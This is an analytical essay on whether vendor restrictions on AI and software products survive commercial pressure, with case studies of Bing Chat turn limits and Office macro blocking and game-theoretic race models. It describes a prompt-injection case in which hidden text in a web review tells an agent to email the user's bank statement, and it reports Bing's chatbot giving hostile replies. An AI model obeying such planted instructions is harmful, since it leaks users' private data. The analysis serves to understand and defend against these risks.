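# How durable are capability restrictions on AI products under commercial pressure?

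## What is a capability restriction, and what would it mean for one to last?

A capability restriction is a limit that a vendor (the company that makes and ships a product) places on what its product does, or on who can use one of its functions, even though the product could do more. Software companies have imposed such limits for decades. A word processor may block small programs in emailed documents, and a browser may keep an add-on off until the user clicks on it. Since 2023, vendors have put similar limits on AI products. A chatbot may end a conversation after a set number of questions, or an assistant may draft an email but wait for approval before sending it.

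Some AI safety plans depend on these limits. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers be ready to block particular users, cap how often people can use the model, remove a feature, forbid a use, or shut the model down if they discover a danger after release. The plan requires the developer to keep control of the model, so it excludes models that anyone can download. The developer must also keep the limits in place when customers ask for their removal, which depends more on commercial incentives than on engineering.

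### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in how much stands between an ordinary user and the function. The order below runs roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Restriction | What the user meets | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Function absent | Nothing; the product ships without it | Only the vendor |
| Released to a few | A waitlist, an invitation or a paid tier | The vendor, who chooses the users |
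| Off by default | A switch in the settings | The user, or an administrator at work |
| Hard block | A refusal with no one-click way past it | The user through several deliberate steps, an administrator, or nobody |
| Soft block | A prompt with a button such as "allow" | The user, with one click, on the spot |
| Warning | A notice beside a function that works anyway | There is nothing to lift |

A default is the setting a product has before the user or an administrator changes it. An override is anything a user does to get past a restriction, such as clicking "allow", changing a setting or adding a standing exception. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the terms "soft block" and "hard block" for add-ons. Users could override a soft block, which Mozilla used for add-ons that broke its rules without being malicious, but not a hard block, which it used for malicious add-ons.

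The ranking is only rough. A switch on the first page of the settings may hold back fewer people than a block that only an administrator can lift, and a waitlist that admits thousands of people a day is hardly a restriction. Vendors also combine several kinds of restriction in one product. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists a waitlist, a compulsory sign-in, a limit on conversation length and notices about errors for its chatbot.

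### Macros, plug-ins, agents and prompt injection

A macro is a small program stored in a document and run by the application that opens it. An accounts department might use one to turn raw sales figures into a monthly report. An attacker can send out a document whose macro installs malicious software, so a vendor that blocks the attack risks blocking the report too. A plug-in is third-party code that runs inside a browser and gives web pages abilities the browser lacks. The best known were Flash, which played video and games, and Java, which ran small applications. A flaw in a plug-in could let a malicious page gain access to the visitor's computer.

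An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, clicking in a browser or sending messages. It combines a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict words, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions. What an agent can do is separate from what its owner allows it to do, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents by what they are allowed to do. At the lower levels, an agent only suggests steps and people carry them out. At higher levels, the agent acts, but a person must approve the action or be able to undo it. At the top, people set rules in advance and leave the agent to work. A vendor can therefore loosen a restriction without changing the model.

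Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a plumber on a review site and email for a quote. One review contains an instruction for AI assistants to attach the user's latest bank statement, written in white on a white background so that human readers won't see it. The agent may treat this as part of the task and send the statement to a stranger. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, say agents are vulnerable because they unavoidably mix instructions with data. Microsoft (2026) tells users of its Copilot assistant that agents may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". A confirmation prompt showing the email and its attachment before sending would stop the theft, provided the user reads it.

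### Who pushes against a restriction

Rivals are the most obvious source of pressure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model out of caution may lose ground to one that does not. They add that taking something away from paying customers can lose the company money, create legal problems and damage its reputation. Users also complain, often in public and within hours.

Business customers are a slower but probably stronger force, because they build their work on a feature and then cannot easily do without it. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour after users ask for it. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and start-ups build products on them. When journalists uncover serious misuse, the company restores the old limit but exempts pre-approved customers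 in fields such as energy and emergency services. Some months later, it lifts the limit again.

Revenue puts pressure on restrictions in a less visible way, since a vendor can sell the removal of a limit. Agents add a further difficulty because people buy them to save work, and every approval prompt leaves the user with a little more to do. Michael and Roesner therefore find the old trade-off between security and ease of use sharper for agents than for earlier software.

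### Three measures of durability

Whether a restriction has "lasted" depends on what one counts, and three measures are useful.

- **Time until the first loosening.** This is the number of days between the vendor imposing the restriction and first relaxing it, by raising a limit, admitting more users, adding an exception or moving to a weaker kind.
- **Share of use still governed.** Of all the occasions on which people use the function, this is the fraction to which the restriction still applies.
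- **What replaced it.** A vendor that drops a limit may put nothing in its place, or a warning, or a different restriction, or a repair of the fault that made the limit necessary.

The first is the easiest to establish because vendors announce changes, but it doesn't distinguish a trivial adjustment from a complete removal. The second matters most for safety, but outsiders can seldom calculate it because the vendor holds the usage data. The third determines whether a loosening was a retreat, since a company that lifts a limit after fixing the underlying problem has done what both its customers and its critics wanted.

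A restriction can remain the default setting and still apply to only a small share of use. Suppose 100 people use an agent that asks permission before each action, and ten of them account for 80% of its actions. If those ten turn the prompts off, 90% of accounts still have the default, but the restriction covers only 20% of the agent's actions. Heavy users are also the people the prompts interrupt most.

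This can also happen without anyone changing a setting. One click can approve a whole class of later actions, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records whether approval in each product covers one action or all the following ones. Users who face too many prompts tend to grant more than they should, according to earlier research that Michael and Roesner cite. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. A vendor can have the same effect by exempting its largest customers or by launching a second product without the limit.

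### A worked example: the turn limits on Bing Chat

Microsoft opened an AI chatbot inside its Bing search engine to a wider audience on 7 February 2023. It did not limit the length of conversations (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Within days, users were posting hostile and distressed replies from the chatbot. Prakash (2023) relayed one exchange in which the chatbot described itself as "betrayed and angry" after its user turned out to be a journalist.

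Microsoft first described the problem in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, writing that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers had not intended. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who ran the service, gave a more precise explanation to the programmer Simon Willison, who published it in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). Parakhin said that if a user wrote rude or strange things for many turns, the model stopped distinguishing the user's lines from its own and began to predict the user's next line instead of answering.

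The remedy was a cap on "turns", each made up of one question and one reply. *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (OnMSFT, 2023) dates the cap to 17 February. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) dates the first increase to 21 February, and *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) logged most of the steps in March.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Microsoft's stated reason |
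|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Very long sessions confuse the model |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats back |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | A step promised on 21 February |
| Early March | 8 | 100 to 120 | None; Microsoft made the change quietly |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality" |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | None |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | None |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | A general line about responding to feedback |

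By the first measure the cap lasted four days. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that it made the change because many users had asked for longer chats. Endicott, in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, reported a backlash on social media. One extra turn is a very small concession, though, and Microsoft promised more in its post. After 104 days both limits were six times their original level.

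The share of use that the cap restricted is harder to judge, because it applied to every conversation but cut short only some of them. When the cap was introduced, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap therefore never stopped much of overall use. But the problems occurred in long sessions, and at first the cap prevented all of those. On 14 March Microsoft raised the cap to 15 turns, the length at which it had begun to see odd behaviour, and eleven days later it raised the cap further. So the restriction covered the danger it was meant for during less than four weeks, although some turn limit remained in place far longer.

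Microsoft did replace Bing Chat's strict turn limits with other measures. On 24 February Parakhin announced a new tagging system, presumably to mark who had said what, and a rewritten set of standing instructions for the model. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) quotes him calling the new instructions a prerequisite for more turns. In early March Microsoft added a counter that showed users how many turns they had left, and a choice between precise, balanced and creative answers. When the session limit rose to ten, Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, credited the engineers' progress in a post reproduced in Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023). Microsoft seems to have addressed the problem rather than simply given in to pressure. But it included no measurements of long sessions in these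 announcements, so readers had to take the improvement on trust, and it had already said it would raise the limits before the fix was in place.

Microsoft later relaxed these limits. By 16 January 2024 the free version of the product, renamed Copilot in November 2023, had no daily limit, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In February Microsoft (2024) still listed a limit on turns per session among its safeguards against "conversational drift". In April it removed both limits for businesses that paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365. The change did not reach everyone at once. In May a business customer who was still getting the limit message complained in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* that it was "incredibly annoying" (Zhamatix, 2024).

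By mid-2024, Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* listed limits of 30 turns per chat and 300 chats per day for work accounts without a subscription, and unlimited use for those with one. The turn limit, originally a safeguard, had become a difference between the free and paid products. Subscribers also got a newer model, which may have handled long conversations better, but Microsoft presented the change as a benefit of the subscription and not as the result of a safety test. Microsoft's list of safeguards for the consumer version, published in November 2026, includes a reminder to take a break after long use but no turn limit.

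The Bing limit applied to conversation, not action. Bing Chat in early 2023 could search the web and write text. If it went wrong in the twentieth turn, it produced an unpleasant paragraph, and the user could close the window. Microsoft noted in that first week that users already wanted the chatbot to book flights and send email. Copilot can now send email, schedule meetings and manage files, and it asks the user to approve sensitive actions first. Mistakes in such actions can affect other people and may be impossible to undo, and attackers have a reason to provoke them. The Bing case is good evidence of how fast complaints can move a vendor when failure would embarrass it, but much weaker evidence about limits whose failure would cause customers to lose money or data.

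## Why would a company release a powerful feature before it is safe?

Microsoft could loosen the turn limits on Bing Chat at little risk, since a bad conversation caused it only some embarrassment. An agent can do real damage, for example by sending a bank statement to a stranger. Economists and security researchers have nonetheless given several reasons to expect vendors to release such agents before making them safe, and some of those reasons are much older than AI agents.

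### Early market share and other people's losses

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad engineering. He recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that people often trace the field of security economics to this paper.

Arriving early in a software market is very valuable, because three conditions together tend to produce one dominant firm. A product gains value as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. The first copy may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing, so competing on price alone drives prices towards zero. Customers also find it expensive to switch once they have built their work around a product. Anderson quotes the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly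 rational behaviour in many such markets.

A platform vendor also has to attract developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 therefore shipped with little protection. Windows NT did have access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed risky services switched on, so the controls stayed in the product but often made no difference.

A company's decision to release a feature may also depend on who bears the losses when something goes wrong. Anderson compares how banks handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Anderson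 expects trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails.

Customers do not necessarily press companies to make a feature safe, because much of the harm can fall on other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer but hardly $1 to stop it attacking someone else's. If an attacker tricks an accountant's agent into leaking a client's records, much of the loss falls on the client, who chose neither the agent nor its settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing a product does not include all of its cost to society.

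Buyers also struggle to reward careful vendors because they can't tell which vendors are careful. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market holds 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are on sale. Buyers have similar trouble judging how well an agent resists prompt injection, but they can see in a five-minute demonstration that it refuses to send email.

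### Why an agent that acts outsells one that only advises

Anderson's reasons apply to software in general. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) adds one specific to AI. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to a person. Branwen calls such a system a "tool AI" and one that carries out its own decisions an "agent AI". He argues that a world that relies on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium" because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage over everyone who doesn't.

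Part of that advantage is speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the rest takes. If a task takes ten minutes, five for the AI's work and five for a person to check and approve it, making the AI ten times faster still leaves five and a half minutes. Even an infinitely fast AI would only halve the total time. Each increase in the model's speed therefore makes the approval step look like a bigger delay, although it still takes five minutes.

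The person's contribution may shrink as well. Branwen cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess favors this argument, though, because its rules are fixed and no opponent can hide instructions in the board. A person who approves an agent's email may catch an attack that a better model would still miss.

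Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to examine, what to look up and how long to compute. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can match any tool. This argument matters less for product restrictions, because a vendor can train one model and sell it both as an adviser and as an agent. A customer who turns off its actions loses the saved labour but keeps most of the intelligence. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

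Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software but writes in a personal capacity, describes a tradeoff between an agent's safety and its appeal to buyers in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025). Running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's data or passwords, means that an attacker who takes it over can do little damage. But the agent also can't book a restaurant, order flowers and email a calendar reminder to the user's wife, so a buyer who doesn't know the risks will find it much less appealing.

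A better defence might take years to arrive. Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* points out that the science of secure operating systems was already mature in 1995, and Microsoft's problem was moving its customers onto one. Nobody had a comparable design for AI when the essay appeared, so a vendor that waited for one would have had no release date to plan for. OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic were all selling agents anyway, even though hidden instructions could subvert them. Anthropic advised users of one new Claude feature to watch it and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

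### Two vendors and a market worth 100

Lawrence says companies rush because "everyone is scared" that a rival will win the market with a less cautious and more powerful product. He compares AI companies to the United States at the end of the 1950s. By his account, the Soviet Union had four working intercontinental missiles, but Americans had convinced themselves that it had a thousand. The United States then built a thousand of its own, and the Soviet Union followed. On this view, a vendor may abandon a restriction because of what it imagines a rival is about to do.

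A hypothetical example shows how far such fears can be rational. Two vendors share a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to ship a risky feature. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one ships, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. A vendor that ships also causes expected harm of 40, of which it bears 10 and customers and outsiders bear 30. The table shows one vendor's result after subtracting its share of the harm.

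| | Rival withholds | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor withholds** | 50 | 30 |
| **Vendor ships** | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Shipping gets a vendor 60 instead of 50 if its rival withholds, and 40 instead of 30 if its rival ships. Both vendors therefore ship and get 40 each, although they would have gotten 50 each if both had withheld. The rest of society fares even worse, bearing 60 of harm that it did not cause.

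Shipping the feature adds 20 to a vendor's sales whether or not its rival ships, so it stops being worthwhile once the vendor bears more than half of the 40 in harm it causes. Suppose the vendor bears 60% of that harm, or 24. If the rival withholds the feature, the vendor gets 46 by shipping and 50 by withholding. If the rival ships, the vendor gets 26 by shipping and 30 by withholding. Both vendors therefore withhold, without needing to trust each other.

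The share of the harm a vendor must bear before it withholds the feature depends on how much it gains by shipping first. With strong network effects, the split might be 90/10, so shipping would gain the vendor 40 in sales and it would have to bear all of the harm before it became indifferent. If being first brought only 55, the vendor would withhold the feature even if it bore just a quarter of the harm. The threshold also depends on the vendor's estimate of the harm. At the original 70/30 split, a vendor that believes the harm is 20 when it is really 40 will keep shipping until it has to bear all of the harm it expects.

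### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the choice beyond the example's two options by letting competitors decide how careful to be. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, then picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

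A team counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than dropping precautions, since a team can gain at most one point by dropping them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, teams know nobody's skill, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. With two bitter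 rivals (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time.

The formulas for all three of the paper's information cases give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
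| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Weak teams are then the ones that cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. More surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions that an uninformed team lacks.

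The 2013 model describes a race with a single finish and a disaster that ruins everyone in it, whereas software vendors release many versions, copy one another and often survive their failures. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to the software market by letting two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can occur. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so they cannot use information about a rival to respond when it abandons restraint.

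A new product feature is public from the day it launches, which should encourage companies to show restraint. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger means danger to the firms' own future profits, so a feature that mostly harms other people counts as low risk, however badly it harms them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate two causes of racing, the prize for winning and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger. In its scenario, three companies move from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, while under a common rule they take 69 months and run a risk of about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of that gap. This share falls to 69% if the starting risk is 25%, and it is also smaller if the other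 cause is removed first. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from an illustrative scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. The paper also finds that a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

### Why restrictions might hold

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

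Even without a regulator, buyers can give companies some incentive to make their products safe. Buyers who can tell which products are safe will pay more for them, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years has a reputation to protect. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and work at companies care about more than profit. The first company to release a product also doesn't always win, since later ones can learn from its mistakes and spend less on research. Their paper focuses on more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

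Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. An agency that reduces such accidents lowers its costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it can't collect the full value of its safety work in fees.

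Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms using the AI bear the cost of accidents, which Anderson doubts. But it describes many business customers of AI companies fairly well. A bank that deploys an agent will be held responsible for the agent's errors, and unlike individual users, it has lawyers and security staff who can demand controls before it buys. Askell and colleagues themselves expected the usual incentives to be weaker for AI than elsewhere, since buyers can't easily judge a complex model and even its developer may misjudge the risk.

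Rivals could also agree to hold back. Askell and colleagues describe the condition for this: a company must expect a better result from cooperating than from not cooperating, which depends partly on how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. With the invented figures, trust alone isn't enough, because shipping brings 10 more whatever the rival does. But if an agreement makes a vendor lose a further 15 for shipping while the other holds back, shipping alone brings 45, and withholding becomes the better choice for a vendor that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will also withhold. Lawrence's missile comparison matters here because a false belief about the rival could be enough to break the agreement.

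Repeated interaction also makes an agreement easier to keep, as Askell and colleagues note. Suppose the two vendors face the original choice every year, and if one breaks the agreement, the other ships from then on. A vendor that breaks it earns 60 in the first year and 40 a year afterwards, while one that keeps it earns 50 every year. A vendor that values next year's income more than half as much as this year's should therefore keep the agreement. This result depends on customers won by cheating being free to switch again the following year, which lock-in may prevent.

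Industry agreements have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which has a fairly good reputation, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which has a weaker one, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs the nuclear body. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, and that President Trump described it as "morally binding". Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In the example, such a promise would leave the reward for shipping alone at 60 unless customers punished the breach. Nvidia's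 chief executive, Jensen Huang, evidently expects they would, since he said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned".

### What each side predicts

Both arguments allow for some restrictions that last and some that don't. They differ on what a vendor responds to, which can be tested against the history of actual products.

| What to look for | If competition wears restrictions down | If safety pays |
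|---|---|---|
| What precedes a loosening | A rival's launch or users' complaints | A repair, with test results to support it |
| What business customers ask for | Fewer interruptions | Stricter controls, which they pay for and keep |
| How a cautious vendor fares | It loses customers or copies its looser rival | It keeps its customers or gains more |
| What follows harm to outsiders | Little, until the cost reaches the vendor | Prompt tightening, to protect the vendor's name |

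Both accounts can explain why a vendor tightens its product after an attack, so how long the vendor waits matters more than the change itself. If attackers exploit a feature for years and the vendor acts only when large customers threaten to leave or a law makes it pay, Anderson's account looks right. If the vendor acts within weeks, while most of the victims are still not its customers, that is better evidence for the other account.

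## How did Office macros come to be blocked by default?

Microsoft found out in 1995 that viruses could spread through macros in Word documents. It began blocking macros in files from the internet by default in July 2022, almost 27 years later. In the meantime it added a series of weaker restrictions, most of which users could lift with a click or two.

| Year | Restriction | How a user could lift it |
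|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Word 97 warns before opening a document with macros | Click "Enable Macros", or clear a checkbox to stop all warnings |
| 1999 | Word 2000's "High" level ignores unsigned macros | Lower the level to "Medium" or "Low" |
| 2000 | An Outlook update refuses risky attachments | No way past it for users; administrators can make exceptions |
| 2007–2010 | Office disables macros and displays a bar above the document | Click "Enable Content" |
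| 2010 | Protected View opens internet files as read-only | Click "Enable Editing" |
| 2016 | A policy blocks macros from the internet, if an administrator turns it on | No one-click way past it |
| 2022 | Office blocks macros from the internet by default | Tick "Unblock" in the file's properties, or use a trusted folder or publisher |

### Concept and the Word 97 warning

Before 1995, viruses attached themselves to programs, so people could open a document without worrying. Concept, which appeared that summer, was a macro that copied itself from one Word document to another. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* calls it basically harmless because it only displayed a box with the number 1 and an OK button. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that it also made documents hard to save, and that Microsoft had accidentally sent it to hardware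 manufacturers on a CD-ROM. Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, called it "a wake-up call" because the same thing could happen to many other applications.

Microsoft's first remedy was a free tool, ScanProt. It removed the Concept virus but no others, and warned users whenever they opened a document containing macros. Only people who heard about the tool and installed it got the warning.

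Word 97 came with a macro warning turned on by default. The warning, which Microsoft's *WD97* reproduces, included the line "Some macros may contain viruses that could harm your computer" above buttons for enabling or disabling macros. This was a soft block, and it appeared whether or not the macros were harmful. Someone who opened the same sales report with macros every month had to click "Enable Macros" each time.

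Users could also turn the warning off permanently by clearing one checkbox. Microsoft's *WD*, a list of common questions about macro viruses, includes one from a user who never shared or downloaded files and was tired of the prompt. Microsoft advised against disabling it but explained how.

The warning also had gaps. Word 97 did not display it for files in the user's templates folder, because Microsoft assumed people knew what they had saved there. In January 1999, Microsoft patched a flaw that let macros run without warning if they were in a template linked to the document rather than in the document itself (Microsoft, 1999).

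### Melissa and signed macros

Two months later, the Melissa macro virus caused serious damage. CERT/CC, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports of it on 26 March (CERT/CC 1999). The virus arrived as a Word document attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew, with the message "Here is that document you asked for". If the recipient opened the document with macros enabled, the virus emailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read.

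Melissa used abilities that Word already gave macros, which could run other programs and change Word's own settings, rather than a new flaw. It first lowered the macro security setting so that the user would get no warning about later macros. One click on "Enable Macros" could therefore remove the restriction permanently. The virus's author, David Smith, acknowledged in a plea agreement that it had caused more than $80 million in damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

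Word 2000, already in use when Melissa spread, had three levels of macro security. "Low" ran every macro, and "Medium" displayed the familiar prompt. "High" silently ignored macros unless they were digitally signed by a source the user trusted. A digital signature is a code that identifies the author and reveals any later changes. "High" was much stronger than a warning because users had no button to click to run the macros in a stranger's document.

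The strict level became the default, but it disabled useful software. Cadzow's *Microsoft Office*, a guide by a small IT firm, notes that many third-party add-ins had no signature and would not work until the user lowered the level. Lowering it for one add-in lowered it for every other document too. The guide explains how to choose Medium or Low, and recommends Low only for people with antivirus software.

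### ILOVEYOU and the Outlook update

In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm clogged email systems around the world. It arrived as an email attachment and was a script, a small program in its own file, rather than a macro. At the time Microsoft offered a mild protection for Outlook 2000 that warned users about attachments such as programs and made them save the file to disk before opening it.

Within about two weeks, Microsoft announced an Outlook update. InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft's Security Moves* reported that Outlook would refuse to open certain kinds of attachment, including the kind that had carried the worm, and that users could not override this. The Associated Press, excerpted in Linux Today's *Microsoft alters Outlook e-mail to block viruses*, pointed out that the block would stop all attached programs, "good or bad". The update also made Outlook ask the user before another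 program could read the address book or send email, and it tightened the security settings for code inside messages.

Complaints began before the update was available. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Love Bug Fix* (2000) warned that the update "may end up affecting users more than the bugs did". In Computerworld's *Microsoft Secures Outlook* (2000), John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said Microsoft had rushed it out to answer criticism, and some IT managers found it too restrictive. The newsletter Woody's Office Watch, reproduced in *Virus protection*, called it "overly restrictive and ill-conceived" and objected that users could not uninstall it or turn it off.

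Microsoft released the update on 8 June, three weeks late, according to Computerworld's *Outlook patch ships* (2000). By then it had added options for administrators to customise the restrictions, in response to feedback from customers, partners and security experts, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Outlook Security Update Now Available* (2000). So Microsoft loosened the restriction before most people had it, but it let administrators make exceptions rather than giving every user an "allow" button.

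The block lasted, although at first it protected only people who downloaded it, and Outlook 2000 users also needed a separate service release. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* lists it as a default feature of Outlook 2002 and 2003, by which time it covered 71 types of attachment. A growing share of users therefore had the block as customers moved to newer versions. Microsoft probably found it easier to keep than a block on macros would have been, because few companies relied on emailing programs, while many relied on spreadsheets with macros.

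### Why macro malware declined and came back

Cadzow wrote that by 2007 macro viruses were "not a big threat" and antivirus software detected them easily. The signature requirement probably helped, since unsigned macros from strangers no longer ran under the default settings. Attackers also had other methods, such as exploiting flaws in browser plug-ins and in ActiveX controls, small programs that could run inside web pages and Office documents.

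Office 2007 then replaced a fairly hard block on macros with a soft one, five years after Bill Gates's 2002 memo told Microsoft's staff to put security before new features. Office still disabled macros by default, but a bar above the document let users turn them on, even if the macros were unsigned. In Office 2010 this took one click on an "Enable Content" button. Office also remembered the choice, so the macros in that file ran without a prompt from then on.

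Unlike the old levels, the bar let users enable an unsigned macro they needed without lowering their protection against all the others. But it also meant that an attacker only had to persuade someone to click a button.

Protected View, introduced in Office 2010, opened files from the internet as read-only in an isolated part of the program, where macros could not run. This added a second click, because the user had to click "Enable Editing" to leave Protected View before clicking "Enable Content" to run the macros. The user could click both without knowing anything about the file.

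Attackers responded by putting instructions in the document itself. Sophos' *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* describes documents that explained which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it, and gave a believable reason. A reader might open a supposed invoice and see a blurred page with a note saying that the file came from an older version of Word and would display properly if they clicked "Enable Content". Attackers could adapt the excuse to the victim, while Microsoft's warning was the same for every file. Criminals used this method to install Emotet, a malicious program that Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* gives as an example.

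By March 2016, macro malware was "once again on the rise" (Martin, 2016, *Throwback Thursday*). Microsoft responded with a policy for Office 2016 that let administrators block macros in files from the internet. Employees covered by the policy had no "Enable Content" button to click, so attackers could no longer trick them into enabling macros with a document that had an arrow pointing at the button.

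But the policy was off by default, and still was six years later, as Sophos' *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* noted in February 2022. Microsoft recommended it to companies, and many adopted it, but home users had no administrator to turn it on. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, policies still work only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not in the edition for smaller businesses. Large customers with security staff could therefore protect themselves, while the people least able to judge a macro still saw the bar that let them enable it with one click.

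### The 2022 block and its rollback

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word on Windows would block macros in files from the internet by default. Users who opened such a file would see a red bar with a "Learn More" button instead of "Enable Content". Microsoft said attackers were sending macros to people who "unknowingly enable them", and that it had to make enabling them harder.

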